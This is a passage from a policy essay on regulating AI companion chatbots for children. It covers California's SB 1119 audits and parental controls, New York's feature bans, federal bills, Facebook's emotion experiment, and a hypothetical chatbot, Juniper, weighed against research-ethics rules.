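| Parent | Whether to change the default settings and whether a child under 16 may use the chatbot |
| Child | Nothing about the settings or safeguards |

The chatbot must remind children, in language they can understand, that it is an AI system. Children with linked accounts must be told in advance that the company may alert a parent, and the company must tell them when it does so because of a suicide threat. Doctors give teenagers a similar warning about the limits of confidentiality.

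Companies must also test their safety features every two years with representative samples of children and parents. This is the closest the law comes to consulting children, but the tests concern whether families can find and use the features. Companies do not have to ask children what bothers them about the chatbot. A researcher would normally need a 15-year-old's assent for a questionnaire, but the law gives that teenager no right to turn off the chatbot's memory once a parent has turned it on, even for conversations about something private.

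The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes a warning that the appeal of AI companions "may make consent to these interactions illusory". As with AI toys, this is a reason to doubt that a child's eagerness amounts to consent, but it doesn't justify ignoring a child's refusal.

### What the auditor checks

The law requires audits of large companies' chatbots every two years. A large company must also have a chatbot audited before a substantial change if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. This gives the company an incentive to find no increase. Research boards had a similar incentive when reviewing HIV trials that included foster children, because a board that classified a trial as beneficial did not have to find advocates for the children.

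SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies if Assembly Bill 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom has signed that bill, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the second version will almost certainly apply. The official summary of SB 1119 mentions an auditor who certifies the results under penalty of perjury, but only the first version contains that requirement.

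Under AB 1405, the auditor signs a statement that the audit followed that law's rules, but does not certify that the chatbot is safe. A company officer must separately attest that the company's summary to the state is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to be independent. They cannot have a financial interest in the company beyond reasonable pay, or audit their own work. Nobody can work on an audit if, within the previous 12 months, they were an employee of the company with a significant role in what is being audited. An auditor cannot seek a job with the company during the audit but can take one afterward, though an earlier version of the bill would have required a year's wait. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again two years later.

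These standards apply to registered auditors, but auditors do not have to register until January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first audits. A company that finishes its audit in 2028 could apparently use an unregistered auditor. The second version of the audit section does not repeat the detailed standards, so the only protection would be SB 1119's general requirement of an "independent third-party auditor".

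The scope of the audit is a more serious limitation. The auditor examines the company's policies, internal controls and documents, including records of how it tested its safeguards. The company must provide all reasonably necessary documentation, but it can restrict copying and note-taking. The law does not expressly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot or read any children's conversations. A careful auditor could still ask to do either, and AB 1405 requires the report to disclose important gaps in access. But a company with thorough records could pass the audit even if its chatbot gave dangerous advice late in a long conversation.

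Companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year do not need an audit until 2032. This exemption largely addresses American Innovators Network's complaint to the Assembly committee that the bill would cost startups too much. It also covers many of the companies most likely to specialize in companionship. A company as small as Character.AI would almost certainly be exempt, even if it accepted children as users.

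### Who sees the audit report

The company writes two summaries of the auditor's report. It must send one to the attorney general within 30 business days and post the other, a high-level summary, on its website within 90 days. Nobody outside the company automatically receives the full report.

The attorney general can obtain the report "for cause", which the law does not define. The company can redact trade secrets and private information about individuals, but must explain what it has withheld and why. The attorney general must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law.

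The attorney general cannot get the report without a reason to suspect the company, but the best evidence might be in the report itself. The attorney general may find a reason in complaints from families or in the summary, which must cover the auditor's findings and any major departures from the law. But a company that wants to hide a problem can describe it mildly in the summary, and the auditor has no duty to alert the state.

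Earlier drafts would have allowed much more outside scrutiny. The April version would have required companies to get an audit every year and send the report to the attorney general. Approved researchers could have studied the reports under confidentiality agreements. From 2028, the attorney general would also have published an annual report with a high-level summary of each audit, common deficiencies, and advice for parents.

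Cost may have contributed to the change. In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that the annual report would create "major costs" every year. Industry groups also opposed the bill as too burdensome, but the bill's published versions do not show who persuaded lawmakers to weaken this part.

The change makes it harder to discover problems that several chatbots share. An attorney general with every report could have compared companies and noticed, for example, if children withdrew from friends more often when chatbots had memory. Separate summaries that companies write about themselves are much less useful for this. A parent choosing between two chatbots may not be able to compare them either, because the law does not require the public summaries to report the same tests.

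Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis plans, notices, default settings or chatbot behavior. The law does not let them sue over a skipped risk assessment or audit, so only public prosecutors can use it to enforce those duties. The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

### New York's bans

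Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 categories of "unsafe" features, including claiming to be human or to have feelings, implying a personal or professional relationship, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy, and promoting self-harm. An operator cannot offer a user any of these features unless it has used an accepted method to establish that the user is an adult.

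Parents cannot waive the bans. The law has no parental controls, risk assessments or audits, which simplifies each person's role. Parents do not have to judge whether a flattering chatbot is good for their child, because the legislature has already decided that it is not. The law also voids contract terms that waive a company's liability under it, so a company could not rely on a waiver that a 15-year-old had accepted.

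The New York law covers far more products than California's. According to *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026), it applies to almost any AI system that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions such as customer service bots that cannot discuss anything else.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, criticized the wording. She told the Associated Press that it raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). She made the same point to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. (LaCasse's article calls the California law Senate Bill 3001, but that is the number of a Hawaii law.)

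The criticism seems justified. One category bans outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the child asks for one. If a student asks whether an essay is convincing, a chatbot that answers "I think the second paragraph is weak" might break the law. Another category bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character, which could stop a history app from speaking as Abraham Lincoln.

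One of the bans could make children less safe. The chatbot must not ask unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, but parents and practitioners who reviewed chatbot replies often wanted it to ask what was wrong. Another ban stops the chatbot from using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. Without that exclusion, the ban, read literally, could require the chatbot to ignore on Tuesday that a child had written about suicide on Monday.

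New York's attorney general can issue rules that clarify these terms, and could specify that a question about a child's safety is allowed. The attorney general can also seek up to $25,000 for each violation. Until the rules exist, cautious companies may remove useful features along with harmful ones. With no audit beforehand, a careless company could break the law for months until someone complains.

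### Objections and replies

Age checks affect adults too. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about a medical problem may not want to upload an ID first, and a database of faces or documents could leak. Both states reduce these problems. California's device signal can give an app only an age group. New York requires companies to offer a choice of methods, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Companies must also delete the information immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. Some risk remains because somebody still has to handle a face scan or an ID before deleting it.

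Companies also object to having to follow different laws in different states. LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. The requirements sometimes overlap. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same age estimation methods will satisfy both California and Colorado. California also accepts a risk assessment or audit done for another law if it is similar enough. But California lets parents turn on a kind of chatbot memory that New York mostly forbids, so a company must either build different versions or give every child the stricter one.

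Another objection is that young people could lose help they value. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Rand study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Neither California's law nor New York's bans chatbots for minors, and California's expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The objection applies more strongly to New York's broad terms and to any rule that makes excluding teenagers the cheapest choice.

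The laws' survival in court may depend on free speech law. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful content. That ruling clearly threatens SB 1119's risk assessments. California can reply that the blocked requirement largely concerned material other people had posted, while a chatbot company would be assessing its own product. The judge in Megan Garcia's case was also not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

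Supporters of age checks can cite a more recent ruling from 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. The ruling offers less support for age checks on chatbots, which mostly discuss things that minors have a right to read. New York's ban on personal opinions looks especially vulnerable because it depends on how the chatbot expresses an idea rather than whether the idea harms anyone.

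### What Congress might do

Congress could replace much of California's law with a national rule. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors, even with a parent's consent. The SAFE BOTS Act, introduced in the House that December, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to AI, give them crisis information and suggest breaks. It would also override state laws on the same matters, so courts might have to decide whether that includes California's rules on default settings and audits.

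Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Some federal officials have also made broader attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposed federal law that would override them. Under the order, the proposal should not override states' child-safety protections, which gives California and New York some reassurance. But Congress does not have to follow that exception, and the order does not expressly stop the Justice Department from challenging a child-safety law.

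## Reviewing AI products as if they were research on children

A university researcher would normally need a review board's approval to watch ten children talk to a companion chatbot, but the company that makes the chatbot can offer it to a million children without asking any board. Even California's new law leaves the company to judge the risks itself. This difference between researchers and companies became a public controversy in 2014, when Facebook published an experiment on its own users.

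### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main list of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user, but stayed visible on the friend's own page. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014.

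The effects were tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, users wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers measured users' words rather than their moods, and the journalist Robinson Meyer (2014) reports in *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* the criticism that their software could count "I am not happy" as partly positive. But Kramer and his colleagues pointed out that on a service as large as Facebook, even the smallest of these effects would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

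The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. According to *In re*, the privacy group EPIC's account of its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the policy in force at the time did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added those words four months after the experiment. The company replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, and called the suggestion of research without permission "complete fiction" (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*). Even if the policy did cover the experiment, a user who had read all of it could not have known that the experiment was happening or declined to take part.

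The sample probably included teenagers. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13, anyone who viewed the site in English could be selected, and the published paper reports no age limit. A university running the same study on 14-year-olds would normally have needed their parents' permission or a board's decision to waive it. Even this requirement might not apply, because the US rules define children as people too young to consent to the procedures in the study. Someone could argue that a 14-year-old who can join Facebook without a parent's permission can also consent to a study of it. If so, the research rules would give teenagers who use chatbots little more protection than the products' own sign-up rules.

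### Why no review board had to approve it

The US research rules mainly cover research that the federal government conducts or funds, and trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Facebook ran this experiment itself. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board did not need to review the project because Hancock had seen only the results. By then, a review could not have protected anyone in the experiment, which was already over. But according to the paper, all three authors helped design the research, and a review would have been most useful at that stage.

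In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that the journal expects authors to follow the federal rules but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. He defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting participants opt out.

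Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, told Maryland's attorney general that Facebook had broken federal and state law, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?* They made the same accusation against the dating site OkCupid, which had removed users' photos for a day to see how people would behave. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In 2002, the year after the *Grimes* ruling on the lead paint study, Maryland passed an unusual law that extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state.

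Elsewhere, a second reason the rules don't cover a company is that they define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to *generalizable knowledge*. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot to see which keeps children talking longer is trying to improve its product, and it doesn't have to publish the result. Publishing makes the work look more like research, so a company that publishes invites more criticism than one that doesn't.

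President Clinton and a federal committee on radiation experiments favored extending the rules to all research on people. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* reports the prevailing view that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the studies it would cover carry little risk. Those are good reasons not to send every test of a button's color to a review board, but they don't justify exempting an AI companion for children.

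### Review inside the company

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, published the year before the Facebook paper, law professor Calo (2013) proposed a lighter kind of review for companies. He observed that academics must justify their studies to a board even when they hope to help their subjects, while a company can use the same methods to profit at its customers' expense. He did not think companies should face full academic review, because they have to work quickly and protect trade secrets.

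Calo suggested that the government or industry commission a statement of principles like the Belmont Report, which set out US research ethics in the 1970s. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then form a small committee of employees trained in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers and look more closely at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before they demand a refund.

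A committee like this could decide within days, see data that outsiders cannot, and leave a record. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* reports that Calo later said Facebook "would have fared better" with established criteria and a record of why it had approved the experiment.

But Facebook said in 2014 that it already had "a strong internal review process", although Kramer conceded that it had improved a great deal since 2012. Calo's committee would consist entirely of employees, whereas a federal research board must include at least one person with no tie to the institution. Calo expected companies to try to game the system. Employees could probably spot a careless experiment, but would be in a difficult position if the safest choice for children was to remove the feature that brought in the most money.

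A later paper, *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (2025), proposes involving the people being studied. It covers social media experiments in general and notes that ethics committee approval has not settled the disputes over them. A chatbot company could adapt the idea by asking a panel of twelve-year-olds which tests they would mind. The children could not estimate the risks, but they might object to things that adults on a committee would overlook.

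### Approval before sale and recall afterward

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a 2026 policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Gaia Bernstein proposes giving the decision to a government agency. US regulators require companies to show that drugs and many medical devices are safe before selling them. Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so an AI companion sold as entertainment does not qualify. Bernstein would have the agency consider a product's actual effect on health instead of its maker's intention.

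Under Bernstein's proposal, a company would have to show before launching a companion chatbot that its guardrails work, that it does not encourage excessive use, and that it does not displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with the chatbot. A federal agency could order a recall if the product proved dangerous. Bernstein leaves open whether that agency should be the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

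Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because manufacturers know a regulator can force one. A chatbot is easier to recall than a teddy bear, since the company can disable a feature with a remote update, as carmakers already do. Bernstein would require Apple and Google to remove banned apps from their US stores to stop foreign companies from ignoring the rules.

Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on AI companions for minors are really recalls, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. This overstates how flexible some of the bans are. A recall in the usual sense needs a safety test that the product could pass, but the GUARD Act's ban covers AI companions as a category, so a company could return only by making something that was no longer a companion.

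Delay is the main practical objection to approval before sale. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) says it takes about nine years to bring a drug to market and seven for a medical device, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Bernstein points out that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing problems to fix, and that most companies that reapply eventually succeed. So a refusal need not be permanent, but the process is still slow.

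The proposal also faces a constitutional objection, since US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government approval before speech. Bernstein replies that the agency would judge design features, such as flattery and simulated emotion, not ideas. She cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through their design. The verdict helps her case, but it concerned damages after an injury, which courts treat more leniently than a requirement for advance approval.

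Bernstein's third requirement raises a different problem, because a company cannot show that its chatbot does not harm children's friendships unless some children use it for months. Approval would therefore depend on trials with children. If the Food and Drug Administration ran the system, its research rules for children would presumably apply to those trials.

### A test on some children or a release to all

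Many people would find such a trial more disturbing than an ordinary product launch. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argue that this reaction is a mistake. An "A/B test" gives some people one version of something and other people another, to find out which is better. The illusion is that the test is more dangerous than giving everyone version A or version B untested.

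In 2014, she and 32 other ethicists defended the Facebook experiment in a letter to *Nature*. They called it controversial but not "an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that Facebook already studied its users' behavior for profit, and that nobody would be better off if critics punished it for letting others see the results.

She and her colleagues later tested the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read a short story about a leader trying to achieve a goal, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. The leader gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran a test to compare them, and participants rated how appropriate the decision was. In one story, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety steps and could print them on the doctors' badges or on a poster. In a summary quoted in *Are randomised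 controlled trials ethical?*, the researchers report that people often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of the test, even when they had no reason to prefer one policy.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (*Experimentation Aversion*, 2019) argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst part. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. But a test comparing them could average 1, even if nobody objects to experiments as such, because every participant dislikes one of the two policies. When the researchers corrected for this problem, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they examined.

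Researchers still dispute whether the effect is robust. In 2023, Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but they did not find the effect in six modified versions and concluded that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repetition had succeeded and that the other versions had changed too much. Governments seem to behave as Michelle Meyer would predict. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (2025), Norwegian agencies found it easier to roll out a program of uncertain value to a large population than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it.

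Her moral argument does not depend on how common the illusion is. If a company plans to give all its young users a chatbot with long-term memory, it would do better to give it to 5,000 of them first, with a comparison group and someone watching for harm. Fewer children would face the danger, and the company would learn more. But this justifies a test only when the company would otherwise release the feature untested, and it could instead withhold a feature that looks dangerous.

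The purpose of a test matters too. Facebook's researchers said their experiment partly tested whether emotional posts are more engaging, and a chatbot company could use the same method to test which goodbye message keeps children from leaving. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that company tests also tend to be much shorter than medical trials. A test that lasts two weeks would miss most problems that might arise in the third month.

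If the law required review only for experiments, a company could avoid it by releasing a feature to everyone untested. It could also keep testing but stop publishing the results. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, some people think companies did this after the outcry over Facebook. A better rule would require review whenever a company exposes children to a substantial new risk, whether it calls the change a test, an update or a launch.

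### A companion for twelve-year-olds

Suppose a company develops Juniper, a companion chatbot for twelve-year-olds. It remembers earlier conversations, helps with homework, and sends a message to any child who has not opened the app that day. The following assumptions are all invented:

- A million children use Juniper for a year.
- It causes serious harm, such as a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened, to 1 in 10,000 of them. One in ten of the harmed children dies.
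- 100,000 of the users are lonely when they start, and half of the serious harm happens to them.
- Juniper makes 10,000 of the lonely children clearly less lonely. The other users get entertainment and some help with homework.

A trial with 500 children would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one case of serious harm. At the same rate, a product with a million child users would seriously harm 100 of them a year, ten of whom would die.

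If the chatbot Juniper harmed 100 of a million twelve-year-olds who used it, the company might not notice. If 5,000 of them would suffer the same kind of harm in a year without Juniper, the total with it would be about 5,100. Two groups of this size often differ by 100 cases by chance, so even a comparison with a million children who did not use Juniper might not reveal the added harm. Reviewers would have to read what the chatbot had written to the children who were harmed.

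A review board would first consider whether Juniper's risk is minimal (section 46.404). Across all users, the risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year. Only 7% of the board chairs in Shah and colleagues' survey rated a drug study with that risk of death as minimal risk. But about 4 in 100,000 American children aged 10 to 14 die in accidents each year, so the company could argue that Juniper's risk is well within those of daily life.

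That average combines groups with very different risks. Wendler advises boards to assess each group separately if some children face much higher risks. Lonely children have a 1 in 2,000 chance of serious harm from Juniper and a 5 in 100,000 chance of death, which is higher than their yearly risk of death from accidents. The other children's risk is about a ninth as large. A board might accept Juniper as minimal risk for the other children and reject it for the lonely children, who are also the only ones it helps much.

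The company would then probably argue that Juniper offers a prospect of direct benefit (section 46.405), which removes the fixed limit on risk. The outcome would depend on what the board counted as a benefit.

| What the board counts | Who benefits | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from loneliness | 10,000 of the 100,000 lonely children | May pass for lonely children if nothing safer helps as much |
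| Enjoyment | Nearly everyone who keeps using it | May pass for all users, with no fixed limit on risk |
| A better product for future users | Nobody in the trial | Fails |

If only relief from loneliness counts as a benefit, Juniper helps 200 lonely children for each one it seriously harms. Doctors accept worse odds when treating cancer, but loneliness is usually less dangerous. The board must also consider the alternatives. If a weekly school club would help as many children and harm none, Juniper fails wherever there is such a club, though it might still pass in a town without one. Wendler accepts similar results for medicine in poor countries and would deal with the danger of exploitation separately. For Juniper, this would mean giving the riskiest companion to the children with the fewest people to talk to, which resembles the problem with the Baltimore lead study.

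Parents let children swim for fun, although some children drown, so it would be strange to give enjoyment no weight. But if reviewers count enjoyment as a direct benefit, the company can cite hours of use as evidence for approval, which would favor the most habit-forming products. A sensible compromise would let enjoyment justify small risks but keep the fixed limit on risk.

The board could also judge each of Juniper's features separately, as Wendler recommends for the procedures in a trial. The homework help might easily pass. The daily message mostly benefits the company, so the board could hold all of its risk to the limit for research that offers participants no direct benefit, and the company might have to drop the message. This would probably protect children better than a single vote on the whole product.

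Section 46.406 would not help the company much, because it covers research on a child's disorder or condition, and being twelve years old is neither. Loneliness might count as a condition, but the risk to lonely children is probably more than the minor increase over minimal risk that the section allows. The section also requires research to produce vital knowledge, whereas the company designed its launch to win customers.

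That leaves national review under section 46.407. The company could argue that loneliness is a serious problem for children's welfare, and a panel might approve a study of 2,000 lonely children in which clinicians read the worrying conversations. At the assumed rate, one of those children would be seriously harmed unless a clinician stepped in. Approval of the study would not cover selling Juniper to a million children.

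A company with more users can reasonably be expected to spend more on safety, even though the risk to each child stays the same and the benefits grow along with the harms. For a product with a million users, a safeguard that costs $2 million a year and prevents half the serious harm costs $2 per child and spares 50 children. A wrong estimate of the risk is also more dangerous in a large launch. If the true rate of serious harm were ten times the assumed rate, a trial of 500 children would still have about a 60% chance of finding no cases, and 1,000 of the million users would be seriously harmed.

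### When chatbots become part of daily life

The Juniper example compared a chatbot with accidents, but children's daily lives increasingly include chatbots too. Bernstein cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers had used them for personal interactions, such as emotional support or friendship. If most children eventually have AI companions, a board could decide that the risks of these products are ordinary and therefore minimal. A company could make a dangerous product acceptable by selling it widely before anyone reviewed it, and its competitors could cite it to justify their own.

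One reply is that the standard should describe acceptable risks, not just common ones. Binik notes that persistent bullying is part of many children's daily lives but is not acceptable. She proposes counting only the lives of children who are doing well, which would exclude much of this bullying but not dangers that also reach those children. In the late 1970s, 88% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, a level that health officials later treated as a cause for concern. Many of those children had loving families, seemed healthy and had plenty of time to play. A board that used their lives as its standard could have classified a harmful amount of lead as a minimal risk.

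Binik's deeper argument, that everyday risks belong to a way of life people value, handles the example of lead better, because few parents would have kept the lead after learning what it did. Parents can't yet make the same judgment about companion chatbots, because nobody has reliable statistics to show them. The chatbots' popularity is weak evidence that families value them, since companies such as Snap and Meta added chatbots to apps that teenagers already used.

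Most parents in the Pew survey accepted chatbots for finding information, but few accepted them for emotional support. On Binik's view, a search assistant may therefore already belong to an acceptable childhood, while a companion does not. But parents may come to accept companions simply because their children's friends all have them, so requiring risks to be acceptable slows changes in the baseline but does not prevent them.

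A fixed definition of harm would keep the limit on risk from changing with how children live. Wendler quotes guidelines from the Council of Europe and Britain's Medical Research Council that define minimal risk as, at most, "a very slight and temporary negative impact" on a person's health. But Wendler objects that boards would still have to decide what counts as slight.

A simpler rule would leave the kind of product under review out of the baseline. A board could compare Juniper with cycling, team sports and school trips, but not with other chatbots. Somebody would still have to decide which activities belong on the list, but companies could not use children's exposure to chatbots as a reason to expose them to more.

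The chatbots that children already use would still matter in another part of the review. Wendler separates two comparisons. To weigh a treatment's risks and benefits, a board considers what else *the same children* could have. To decide whether any remaining risk is low enough, it compares that risk with the risks in the lives of average children. If a lonely twelve-year-old without Juniper would enter a false birth date and use an adult chatbot, that belongs in the first comparison and may count in Juniper's favor, but it does not make Juniper's risk minimal.

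Even the first comparison can be unfair to children, because Juniper looks better when the other chatbots are worse. A research board has to compare Juniper with the chatbots that already exist, but an agency with Bernstein's power of recall could remove the worst ones and then ask whether Juniper was still an improvement.

### How far the comparison with research holds

Research rules limit risk strictly because other people may gain from what happens to the child, whereas a product is supposed to benefit the child who uses it. Trampolines injure children, but few people think a trampoline maker should have to consult a research board. This is a good argument against applying the full research rules to every AI product, and it seems right for something like a spelling app.

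The argument is weaker when a company also uses children to learn which messages bring them back, or trains its next model on their conversations. Those children bear a risk for someone else's benefit, much as research subjects do. Parents can also see how a trampoline might hurt a child, but not how a companion chatbot might.

Updates are as difficult for research review as for staged testing by age, because a board approves a written plan and researchers normally need new approval to change it. The Food and Drug Administration has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI by approving plans for future changes in advance, so the maker can carry them out without a new application. A regulator could let a company update a companion within agreed limits, such as a maximum share of long test conversations that end badly. New features outside the plan would need another review.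 This would work better against dangerous replies than against a child's gradual loss of friends, which is much harder to measure before release.

Bernstein expects companies to object to the work of monitoring their products, and answers that they already collect the data they would need for advertising and training. That is probably true of hours of use but less true of harm, because a company does not usually learn that a user has gone to hospital. Parents, doctors and schools would need a way to report cases, and somebody would have to match those reports with the conversations.

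Both products and research can be run for profit. Drug companies profit from successful trials, and many pay the boards that review them. But a companion chatbot can earn more the longer children use it, so the same feature may increase both revenue and risk. Bernstein argues that no company can make its chatbot less addictive on its own without losing users to competitors. Character.AI's history partly fits this argument. The company went bankrupt within a year of ending open-ended chat for minors, though it may have failed for other reasons. A rule that applied to every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

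Refusing or delaying a product can also hurt children, as the foster children who missed HIV trials show. Bernstein cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3% reported that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The results are self-reported and the students were older than Juniper's users, but if the figure is even partly right, some young people would lose important help without such a product. On the invented figures, each year of delay would leave 10,000 lonely children without relief and spare 100 children serious harm. Many people would accept that delay, especially if a school club could help some of the lonely children in the meantime.

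A company could reduce the harm of waiting by offering Juniper to a small group of lonely children during the review, with a clinician watching, as the HIV trials gave some children drugs before approval. If the company launched Juniper before the review and the regulator acted later, children might already be attached to it. Bernstein notes that adults have been greatly distressed when companies changed their AI companions' personalities. A recall should therefore stop new sign-ups at once but give existing users a few weeks' warning and a person to talk to, unless Juniper was encouraging self-harm or posed some other immediate danger.
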